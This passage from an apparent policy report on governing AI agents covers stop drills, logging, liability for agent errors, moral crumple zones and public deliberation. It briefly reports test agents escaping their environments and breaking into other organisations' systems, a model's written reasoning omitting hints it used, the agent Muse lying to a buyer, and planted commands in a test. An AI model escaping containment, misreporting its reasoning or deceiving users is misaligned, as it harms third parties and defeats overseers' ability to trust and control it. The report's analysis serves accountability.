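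For the drill, the inspector asks the person on duty to stop the agent and times how long it takes. Like the revocation of a mandate, the stop has to reach everything the agent has set in motion, including queued work. The inspector should then check what the agent left unfinished and whether stopping it left any customer worse off. The inspector should also ask when a reviewer last stopped the agent outside a drill, and how their manager reacted. If the team missed its weekly target and the reviewer had to explain why, the next reviewer will probably let the agent run.

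## Keeping records and assigning responsibility when an agent errs

Even with good flags and a fresh reviewer, two or three of the insurer's eight daily errors still reach customers. A customer who finds one and wants the insurer to correct it or pay compensation has to establish whose agent acted, what it did and which limit it broke. Most of that evidence exists only if someone decided beforehand to collect it.

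### Linking an agent to its principal

An agent that places an order on a website may look like an ordinary browser. To make the agent identifiable, its provider can digitally sign each request with a private key, and the website can check the signature against a public key that the provider has published. The signature proves which company's agent sent the request, but not who the agent was acting for or what that person had authorised.

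For that, the agent has to carry a second credential, issued through the principal's account, that states the scope and expiry date of the mandate. Tobin South and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025 and called it "authenticated delegation". An insurer could use the credential to reject an order outside the mandate. It would not need the principal's name, because the provider could hold the name and release it to a court.

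Signatures are of little use unless websites know which providers to trust, and the FTC register in Senator Warner's bill is partly meant to identify those providers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also started an initiative on standards for agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026), but its standards are voluntary.

### What a log can and cannot show

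When an agent switches a homeowner's insurance, the log should contain what the homeowner authorized it to do, the pages it read, every action with its time and details, and each approval request exactly as the homeowner saw it. The software around the model should write these entries, because a model that has misread a policy will probably also misdescribe it in its own notes.

Logs also have to be kept long enough for people to discover errors. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months. That would be too short for an AI agent that handles insurance, because a homeowner may not discover a bad clause until a storm in the tenth month of the policy. Logs that hold people's emails and claims histories are also a privacy risk, which is a reason to restrict who can read them.

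A good log can establish what an agent did, but the reasons an agent gives are much less reliable, as Goodman warned about Warner's draft. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but nobody can assume that in a particular dispute. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls an agent's account of itself a "post-hoc mirage" and says policymakers should treat records captured by the infrastructure as the only source of truth. That goes a little too far, because an agent's explanation can give an investigator something to check, such as an assumption that the roof was five years old.

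An investigator with a full log can also rerun the task with one thing changed, as a regulator might to test whether commissions sway an agent. If the agent misses the roof clause in 60 of 100 runs when the clause is on page 30, but in 5 of 100 when it is on page 1, the clause's position probably mattered. The investigator needs many runs because the same model can respond differently to identical inputs. They also need the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired, so a rule on logs should also cover access to old versions.

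Many disputes don't depend on the agent's reasons. In Matt Robb's case, a log showing the message with the home address, the permission Robb had given earlier, and no later request for approval would provide most of what anyone needs to know.

### Contesting and undoing a result

The person who hears a complaint must have the power to change the result. A US lender must generally notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The applicant can point out that the lender has the wrong income figure, but that won't help if the staff cannot reopen the case. If a person challenges a decision to take away something they already have, such as a benefit, the deployer should normally not withdraw it before answering the challenge.

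Purchases are easier to undo if the buyer doesn't have to prove an error. Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 traders have had to provide a withdrawal function online. US federal law has no general equivalent. Buyers may miss the 14-day deadline if the confirmation goes to an agent that files it away. A rule-maker could start the withdrawal period when the person receives the confirmation.

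Withdrawing from a new insurance policy does not bring back the old one. A rule that let customers reinstate a cancelled policy on its old terms within two weeks would solve this, though insurers would have to hold the offer open.

### Reporting incidents

In 2026, agents being tested at several AI companies left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, in one case for weeks before the developer noticed (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*). Such cases are one reason regulators want incident reports.

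The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include grave harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights law. A shopping agent is not normally high-risk, so if one bought the wrong insurance policy for 5,000 homeowners, its provider would not have to report the error under this rule. A rule for agents could require providers to report when the same error affects more than a set number of people.

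Near misses are worth collecting too, and the reviewers who catch them need protection to report them. American aviation has offered such protection since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. Regulators should also ask how many actions an agent takes, because otherwise a provider that looks hard for errors will appear worse than one that doesn't.

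### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined how much of this companies make public. They searched public documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies gave substantive comments.

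| What a person contesting an action needs | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| To know that an AI agent was involved | 21 had no documented practice of disclosing this by default |
| To verify which agent visited a website | 7 published stable identifiers and network addresses; 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser; 1, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests |
| To see what the agent did | 10 gave detailed traces of actions and reasoning; 6 gave only summarised reasoning |
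| To stop the agent | 20 documented a way to pause or stop it; 4 that ran autonomously documented none |
| To know whether outsiders had tested it | 3 documented third-party testing |

The researchers looked for public information on eight items about safety, evaluation and social impact for each of 30 agents, and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

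The Index records what companies had published by 31 December 2025, before Muse and OpenAI's dots existed. A missing entry doesn't prove that an agent lacks the feature, and a business customer may receive unpublished documents. But the homeowner and the refused applicant depend on public information, so the gaps matter most for them.

Many agents also have more than one maker. HubSpot, for example, sells a platform called Breeze that businesses use to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use, while its customers cannot inspect the model. A customer harmed by such an agent may need records from both companies to know which one to blame.

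### Who pays for the wrong policy

In the earlier example, the homeowner's mandate barred the agent from buying any policy with a less generous way of paying claims. The agent bought one anyway, a storm destroyed the roof, and the homeowner is $12,000 worse off. Suppose the homeowner got the agent through their bank's app. The bank is then the deployer, a software company is the provider, and the online marketplace where the agent bought the policy is the platform. The homeowner has several possible claims under US law, but none is certain to succeed.

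The homeowner bears the loss unless a claim against someone else succeeds. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The homeowner can argue that the agent had no actual authority because the mandate forbade this purchase. The new insurer will reply that the agent had apparent authority, since the homeowner had given it a card and logins and the insurer had no notice of the limit. A credential that included the mandate would weaken that reply. But even winning this argument would not help the homeowner, because without the contract they would lose the $4,000 that the new policy pays.

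A card dispute could recover the premium at most. In such disputes, according to PYMNTS, the customer may call the charge unauthorised while the bank calls it valid. US law caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not cover use with apparent authority. Payment companies are building their own controls, and Visa's protocol for trusted agents has more than 100 partners, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* (2026). Spending caps and lists of approved merchants would not have stopped this purchase, because it was within budget and from a real insurer.

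The homeowner's best claim is against the bank. If the bank's terms promised to keep to the customer's limits, it broke its contract. The homeowner can also use agency law. If the bank agreed to buy insurance for the homeowner, the bank was arguably the agent and the software its tool. American courts have long held insurance brokers liable for failing to get the coverage they agreed to get.

The bank will answer that it only supplied a tool. The Ninth Circuit did call Perplexity's assistant a tool, but it was interpreting hacking laws. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* that the ruling leaves room for contract and tort claims. For a tort claim of negligence, the homeowner would argue that a careful bank would have made the agent list the differences between the two policies. But many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses,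 so the contract and agency claims look safer.

The homeowner has no contract with the software company and faces the same restriction on negligence claims. The bank does have a contract, but it may limit how much the bank can recover. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, if the bank pays $200,000 a year and 500 customers each lose $12,000, it could recover at most $200,000 of a $6 million loss.

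European law would not close this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a purely financial loss like the homeowner's shortfall in insurance. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in some cases, but the Commission has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) note in *The accountability vacuum*.

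The marketplace probably owes nothing if it displayed the roof clause accurately, but it may owe a good deal if it hid the clause or described the policy wrongly. Its own records could show which it did. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep old versions of their pages so that they can distinguish what they displayed from how a customer's agent interpreted it.

The homeowner's recovery therefore depends mostly on terms that the bank wrote. A better rule would make the deployer pay whenever the log shows that its agent broke an express term of the mandate, even without proof of carelessness. The bank could then pursue the software company, which it is in a far better position to do than the homeowner. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* also favours strict liability, to stop firms from using an agent's reasoning to avoid responsibility. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible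 for agentic AI?* would make service providers liable because they are often best placed to compensate.

Under strict liability, the bank would charge more, and its agent might refuse tasks whose risks most customers would happily accept. Some customers would write "buy nothing worse in any way" and treat the agent as free insurance. The bank should therefore be able to reject a term before it accepts the mandate, provided it clearly tells the customer. The homeowner would then at least know that nobody was checking how the policy paid for old roofs.

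### Refused applicants and California's rule

Someone whose application an AI agent wrongly rejects has no contract with the agent's provider and often none with its deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers, for discrimination. In 2024 a federal court in California let claims go ahead on the theory that Workday, through its screening tool, acted as the employers' legal agent. The court did not decide whether the tool discriminated. PYMNTS treats the case as a preview of how courts may assign liability for AI agents. If the theory holds, an applicant can sue the provider as well as the employer, which matters when the same software has rejected them at dozens of companies.

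Companies have also tried to blame the software. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could get a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, and a company that lets an agent issue refunds would have an even weaker excuse.

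Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence but creates no new right to compensation, so an injured person still has to establish a claim, for example under California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

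The statute also lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A bank could not defend itself in a Californian court by blaming the agent, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that agents' complexity often makes their actions hard to foresee, which limits what negligence law can do. Courts could reduce the problem by asking whether the general kind of error was foreseeable. For example, anyone who sells insurance knows that an agent might miss a clause, even though few people could predict which one.

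The word "used" also covers consumers. If an agent lied to a buyer, as Muse did in Robb's sale, a seller in California could not argue in their defense that the software had made it up. This may be fair to the buyer, but the seller did not write the lie and may have had no easy way to prevent it.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest person tends to take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

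One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish, quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), traces the main causes to the interaction between pilots and automation, which no certification covered. Because the autopilot had done what its certificate required, only the pilots could officially have failed.

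A human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may still be partly at fault. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Blaming the driver was reasonable, but it did not correct these problems, which would also affect other drivers.

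The insurer's reviewer is in a similar position. They have 72 seconds for each of 400 requests a day, and their name is on the approval that cancelled the wrong family's policy. A manager who reads the log will find the reviewer's mistake at once, but the log doesn't record the decision to give one person that many requests.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found that some workers answer for decisions they did not approve. The researchers interviewed 16 Americans who used AI systems at work. Doctors and radiologists treated the software as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. In banks, automated systems approved or denied loans, and staff had to explain the results to customers. The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry" because the worker stays accountable after authority has moved to the system. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone*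 (2026) quotes one finance worker's complaint that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common the asymmetry is, and the researchers did not speak to the managers who bought the systems. But a study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, also described by SmarterArticles, found that employers expect staff to defend AI decisions they did not make.

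People also seem to put more blame on the human when a person and software share a task. Earlier research had found that people readily blame an algorithm for an error, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a human and an AI were jointly responsible, people shifted responsibility onto the human. It hypothesized that they would do so even when they were the human involved. A reviewer may therefore accept blame that belongs largely to whoever set the workload, and an investigation that ends when the reviewer admits fault will miss this.

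### Naming one human owner for each agent

Companies do not agree on who should be responsible for an agent. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that different surveys point to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. A popular remedy is to name one person as the owner of each agent before it starts work.

In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as "autonomous decision makers" will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore worried that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance must fail. The article recommends naming a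 human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the business that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these two recommendations, because a company can name a person much more easily than it can share out responsibility.

Whether naming an owner for an agent helps depends on the kind of responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses a classification of these gaps by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. Sometimes nobody can explain why something happened, and sometimes nobody was in a position to prevent it. A named owner can fill both gaps if they have the logs and the power to stop the agent. In other cases nobody deserves blame, and naming an owner only decides in advance who will be blamed anyway.

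British banking offers a useful precedent for assigning responsibility. Regulators require banks to give named senior managers specific responsibilities, and can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to manage the risks of outsourcing the work. The officer was senior enough to have insisted on better checks, and the bank still paid almost all of the fines.

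A rule for agents could copy those features. The owner should be able to stop the agent, narrow its mandate, hire more reviewers and refuse to use it. They should answer for whether they used those powers sensibly, while the deployer compensates the customers. At the insurer, the owner would probably be the head of customer accounts. If the insurer names the reviewer instead, an inspector can ask whether that person could cut the day's requests from 400 to 200 without anyone's permission. The provider needs its own owner for the model and its tests, because nobody at the deployer can inspect those.

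## Deciding whether and how to ask the public

The rules so far leave several limits undecided, such as whether a bank's agent may freeze a suspicious account for six hours or 24, and whether a worker can lose a tenth or a fifth of their usual hours before a manager has to decide. Specialists can estimate the effects of each limit, but people who accept the same estimates may still want different limits.

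### The case for asking

Suppose a bank finds that out of every 1,000 overnight freezes, 100 stop a theft and 900 lock honest customers out of their money until morning. Those numbers don't settle whether the freezes are worth it. A customer who once lost their savings to a fraudster might think so, while a courier who buys fuel at five every morning might disagree. The bank's fraud analysts know far more about theft than either customer, but that gives the analysts no special authority on how much inconvenience other people should put up with.

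Affected people also have a claim to be heard because they did not choose the technology. A job applicant, unlike a shopper using Muse, cannot delete the agent that an employer uses for screening.

If nobody asks the public, companies settle these questions through their default settings. Meta chose which of Muse's actions need the user's consent, and Anthropic chose to let software approve most of what Claude Code does. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) objects that small groups make such rules in private, and that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to put speed ahead of what users want. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says companies are already deploying agents while everyone else debates how much autonomy to allow. Alice Siu helps run Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and the Collective Intelligence Project is a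 nonprofit that organises global dialogues about AI. Both therefore have an interest in more public deliberation, but the examples of Muse and Claude Code support their account of who sets the rules.

### Separating values from facts

Most questions about agents mix facts with values. It usually helps to separate the two before asking the public, because a combined question will get muddled answers.

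| Question | Part for specialists | Part for the public |
|---|---|---|
| May a bank's agent freeze an account? | How many thefts a freeze stops, and how fast staff can investigate | How many honest customers it is fair to lock out for each theft stopped |
| Must an agent ask before it buys something? | How often people spot a bad purchase when the agent asks | Which purchases people want to decide for themselves, even if they would choose no better |
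| Must deployers pay whenever an agent breaks its mandate? | How much prices would rise | Whether all customers should pay a little more so that a few don't bear a large loss |
| How long must companies keep an agent's logs? | How late people discover errors, and how often logs leak | How much privacy to give up for a better chance of redress |

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) makes a similar division for citizens' assemblies, in which a group chosen by lot studies a question over several days and writes recommendations. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist skill. Sharing the details could also be dangerous, so investigators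 should not, for example, tell an assembly how an agent broke out of a test environment.

Questions for specialists can never be fully separated from questions for the public, because specialists decide what to measure. If a bank counts stolen money but not the rent payments customers miss when their accounts are frozen, its figures will favour freezing accounts. Participants should therefore be able to ask for figures they haven't been given.

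### Objections to asking

One objection is that the public knows too little, since agents are still new to most people and many participants will have barely used them. The best reply is that people can learn. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, then survey it again after participants have received a balanced briefing, discussed the issue in small groups and questioned experts. Siu, who has organised hundreds of these polls, says that participants become better informed and better able to weigh competing aims.

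Organisers can check whether the discussion changed people's minds by also surveying a control group that does not deliberate. The poll described in Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* used a control group of around 1,000 people. Organisers can also combine the public's views with specialists' knowledge. In the process described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which also drew on subject experts, participants learned about an issue before discussing it in writing. Legislators, few of whom are engineers, also hear evidence before they vote. The objection that the public lacks expertise therefore fails when a well-briefed group considers a question of value, but it is a good reason to distrust a quick poll about an unfamiliar product and to leave technical questions to specialists.

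Others object that the technology changes too fast for public dialogue to keep up, but some methods are quick. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, reports that each of the Project's global rounds takes one to two weeks on average, from designing the questions to preliminary results. Banks was writing for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants, so the figure may be optimistic, but even a month would be fast. Values also tend to change more slowly than products. Answers about Muse's settings may be out of date within a year, but the public's view on whether an agent may dismiss a worker will probably outlast several generations of agents.

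Emergencies are harder because there is no time to convene an assembly when, for example, an agent is emptying accounts. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. This is a good solution for the kinds of emergency that people have foreseen, but in other cases officials will have to act first and justify their actions later.

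A deliberative process can be useful even in a country with a parliament, if it advises the legislature and leaves the decision there. People vote for a party on dozens of issues at once, so legislators can learn almost nothing from an election result about whether an agent should be allowed to refuse a refund. A deliberative process can fill that gap, but it should not have the final say, because voters can remove legislators who decide badly and cannot remove a hundred people chosen by lot. Having an elected parliament is no reason to avoid consulting the public about rules that companies such as Meta now write, because nobody elected those companies.

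A government that doesn't want to regulate can also use dialogue as an excuse for delay, consulting repeatedly while companies keep deploying agents. To prevent this, interim rules should take effect before the dialogue starts, with an announced date by which they will be confirmed or changed. For example, a rule that agents may not disclose someone's home address without approval doesn't need to wait for an assembly.

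The most serious worry is that a dialogue will give false legitimacy to a plan that was never open to change. Whoever pays for the dialogue usually chooses the questions, and can later cite the answers as public support. A company might ask whether its agent should get permission for large purchases, receive overwhelming agreement, and then define "large" as anything above $500. Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies joined the Stanford forum for which the Collective Intelligence Project designed its dialogue on agents. One reader complained under the Project's announcement that users already distrust these partners. That doesn't show that the results are wrong, but a company selling an agent could obviously use them to claim public support.

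Organisers can ask sponsors to commit themselves beforehand. Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites organisations to become "committed audiences" by promising to take the public's views into account, as OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute did for earlier assemblies. This is better than nothing, but a company can keep that promise without acting on the views. Even a head of state's promise may not be enough. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met in 2019 and 2020 after President Macron promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered. When its members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

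This objection fully holds when the sponsor cannot change the rule or has already decided. A rule-maker in that position should not hold the dialogue. People notice when nothing happens, and many already expect it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth Global Dialogues round, 48.7% of people said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing.

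### Four ways of asking

A rule-maker with a question that the public can answer must choose how to ask it. The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates, because they depend heavily on the country and on whether people have to travel.

| Method | Who takes part | Cost | Time | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A sample of people, each answering alone | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Days to weeks | How common a view is at the moment |
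| Public consultation | Whoever chooses to answer | Little to open, but a lot to read | Two or three months, plus analysis | Which problems and arguments the drafters have missed |
| Deliberative poll | A representative sample, often several hundred people | Often $100,000 or more | Months to prepare; hours or days to hold | What a cross-section of people think once they know more |
| Citizens' assembly | Often 50 to 150 people chosen by lot | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Several weekends over some months | Which compromise people can work out, and their reasons for it |

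A survey is the right choice when people already understand the question. For instance, a regulator can ask customers whether they know they were dealing with an agent. But a survey is a poor way to find out what people think of a 24-hour freeze, because most will never have considered it and will answer anyway.

A public consultation, an open invitation to comment on a proposal, is good at finding mistakes. A single small insurer can tell the drafters that their rule on reinstating cancelled policies would break another law, even if no one else noticed. The count of responses for and against is a poor guide to public opinion, since people with time, money or a grievance are the most likely to write. Consultations also take more work than they seem to. Canada received more than 11,300 responses when it consulted on its national AI strategy in October 2025. If an official spent ten minutes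 on each, reading them all would take about 1,880 hours, roughly a working year.

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both give people time to learn. Participants in a poll then answer privately and need not agree, so the organisers can report how many people support each option. The sample has to be fairly large for this to work; Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy, reports that the Stanford forum of November 2025 had 503 participants. Members of an assembly instead draft proposals together, which suits a question with many linked parts, such as the whole list of reserved decisions. But an assembly of a hundred people is too small to measure opinion precisely, and a persuasive member can sway the rest.

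Assemblies cost the most because organisers have to pay, feed and often house people for weeks of work. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020, had a budget of £520,000, and the French convention, with 150 members, cost more than €5 million. Governments can save money by adding AI to the agenda of an assembly that is already planned. This is one of five models in a report by the British campaign group Connected by Data, as summarised by The Living Library. The others include an independent global assembly and a series of dialogues around the world.

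The methods also work in sequence. A regulator writing the rule on account freezes could open a consultation to learn about cases it had overlooked, such as wages that arrive during a freeze, and then put the revised options to a deliberative poll. Running the poll first would waste participants' time on a draft with mistakes that any bank's lawyer could have corrected.

### What the sixth Global Dialogues round found

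Global Dialogues, the largest international exercise on agents so far, falls between a survey and a deliberative poll. In it, the Collective Intelligence Project regularly asks around 1,000 people across the world about AI. Prolific recruits the participants, who meet on Remesh, an online platform that translates between languages as they write. They spend about half an hour answering questions, giving reasons and voting on one another's statements. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, they don't have small-group discussions or sessions with experts.

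The sixth round, held before the Stanford forum met, was about agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics, even if asking made them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI made an error. Three-quarters of participants thought automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important, and most placed the main responsibility on the companies that build the systems rather than on users or regulators.

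The eight in ten people who prefer agents that ask first clearly value keeping control where the stakes are high. Whether approval requests give them that control is a question of fact, and the results of Anthropic's test with planted commands are discouraging. A legislator who required a pop-up before every payment because of this preference would be treating it as technical advice, which these people were not asked to give. It would be better to accept their aim and choose the means that testing supports, such as fewer requests, spending caps and easy reversal.

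In this round, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. This may not show support for replacing politicians with AI, because participants ranked elected representatives among the least trusted groups they were asked about, while family doctors came first and AI chatbots second. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people are expressing frustration with institutions more than a wish to hand over authority.

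Its ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, supports that reading. A similar share, 36.6%, thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose one that helps them understand the issues while they decide. And 70.6% said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than humans. Evidence of accuracy from the studies of bail and expert judgement therefore does not address their objection.

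### What the sample can and cannot support

The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that its sixth round surveyed a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people in around 70 countries. The recruiters give each region of the world a share of places in the survey that matches its share of the world's population. Banks says they also balance the sample by sex and country in regions with many available participants. In other regions, places are first come, first served, so volunteers from one country may fill the places meant for several.

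Evan Hadfield of the Collective Intelligence Project has measured how well this works. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, divides people into groups, such as women aged 26 to 35 in Kenya, and compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the world's population, *q*:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

A sample that matches the population perfectly scores 1. If the population were half urban and half rural but the sample were 70% urban, the score would be 0.8, because a fifth of the sample would have to be rural instead of urban. With groups defined by country, gender and age, the sixth round scored 0.34, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different groups. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because there are 2,699 groups and even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79.

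Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but then a few unusual answers can move the result. Hadfield calculates that after such reweighting, the sixth round's 1,037 participants give an estimate only as precise as one from about 202 people. With 202 people, the margin of error on the 38% is almost 7 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a random sample of 1,037. The real uncertainty is larger, because these margins assume that people within each group were picked at random, whereas Prolific's participants sign up for paid online studies. Rural people are especially scarce. The Collective Intelligence Project says the ninth round's participants were mostly young (67% were under 35), urban and digitally engaged, and that the round is not a nationally representative poll.

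The majority preference for agents that ask first would probably hold even if the sample were quite unrepresentative. Suppose the sample fairly represents only half of the world's adults. The worldwide share preferring agents that ask first would then fall below 50% only if fewer than one in five of the other half preferred them. That seems unlikely, particularly since people on Prolific, at least in the United States, use AI more than the general public does and see less risk in it.

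The sixth round averaged about 17 participants per country, which is too few to support conclusions about any one country, so a Canadian or Kenyan minister cannot cite it as national opinion. The differences between regions are also weakly supported. The round can justify treating approval for high-stakes actions as a sensible starting point for a rule, which a national survey or deliberative poll should then test.

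### Canada's consultation on AI transparency

The Government of Canada (2026) chose an open consultation, inviting citizens and residents to comment on five areas of AI transparency, including how to track what AI agents do. The survey was open from 23 July to 23 September 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026).

*Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a discussion paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to reorder a household item every month without asking first. The agent misreads the instruction and buys twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. It is unclear whether the consumer, the business running the agent or the agent's developer is responsible, and some businesses already say that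 users are.

The paper then puts four sets of questions about agents:

- whether people are concerned about agents, and where it matters most to know that one is in use;
- who should disclose the use of agents, what they should record, and whom they should tell;
- what information businesses need to use agents safely, and whether they have it;
- whether existing technology, market practices and laws are enough, and what the government should do if they aren't.

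Only the first set of questions is easy for a member of the public to answer, and it is mostly about values. Answering the rest requires knowledge of logs, contracts or liability law, which suits a consultation because people with that knowledge are likely to respond. But none of the four sets covers which decisions an agent should never make. The paper lists ways to disclose how people oversee an agent but doesn't address how much oversight there should be. Respondents concerned about which decisions to reserve for people had to raise the subject themselves, under a general invitation to suggest other issues.

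Lexpert's *Federal government seeks public feedback on improving artificial intelligence transparency* reports that the government urged businesses, researchers, civil society organisations and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups to take part. The government does not appear to have published how many did. Most respondents who have published their answers are organisations or experts. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), by Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposes a law that would make AI companies disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data, and official demands for users' data. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* favours rules proportionate to risk over labelling every use of AI.

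The digital rights group OpenMedia (2026) comes closest to addressing the question that the paper left out. It wants Canadians to be able to refuse consent, contest an AI system's decision and appeal to a human, and it warns the government not to treat disclosure as the answer to every gap. This is a fair criticism of the whole exercise, because telling refused applicants that an agent made the decision informs them but doesn't change the outcome.

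By early December 2026, ten weeks after the deadline, neither a summary of the responses nor a resulting bill seems to have appeared. It is too early to call this a failure, because the strategy that followed the October 2025 consultation took about eight months. At that pace, the results would come in late May 2027. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) told employers that the consultation signals new federal duties to disclose AI in hiring and performance management, but the discussion paper says that the outcome is open and that the government may not act at all.

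Still, the worries about speed and delay both apply here. Meta launched Muse 15 days before the deadline, so anyone who answered in July did so before most Canadians could have tried such an agent. Geist thinks the government's privacy bill, which is supposed to make automated decisions more transparent, is unlikely to do so before 2030. Canada could put a few basic duties in force now and use the responses to refine them. But the government would have to ask a representative sample, rather than rely on these responses, to find out how many Canadians would risk an occasional order of twelve packages in return for never having to confirm a purchase.

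## Running a public deliberation on AI agents and acting on it

A deliberative poll could put the question about repeat orders to a representative sample of Canadians. The organisers would frame the question, draw the sample, have outsiders vet the briefing, run the discussions, survey participants before and after, compare them with a control group and publish the results. The government would then have to respond. Several polls and assemblies on AI have followed most of these steps, and some made mistakes that future organisers can avoid.

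### Framing the question and drawing the sample

A question is useful if people could reasonably disagree about it and each answer could lead to a rule. Almost everyone would agree that "AI agents should respect users' wishes", but a drafter couldn't base a specific rule on that. For repeat orders, the organisers could offer three options: the agent never asks, it asks every time, or it asks only if the price or quantity has changed. The briefing should give the drawbacks of each. Asking only about changes would probably stop the order of twelve packages, but the agent would keep buying nappies for a child who had outgrown them.

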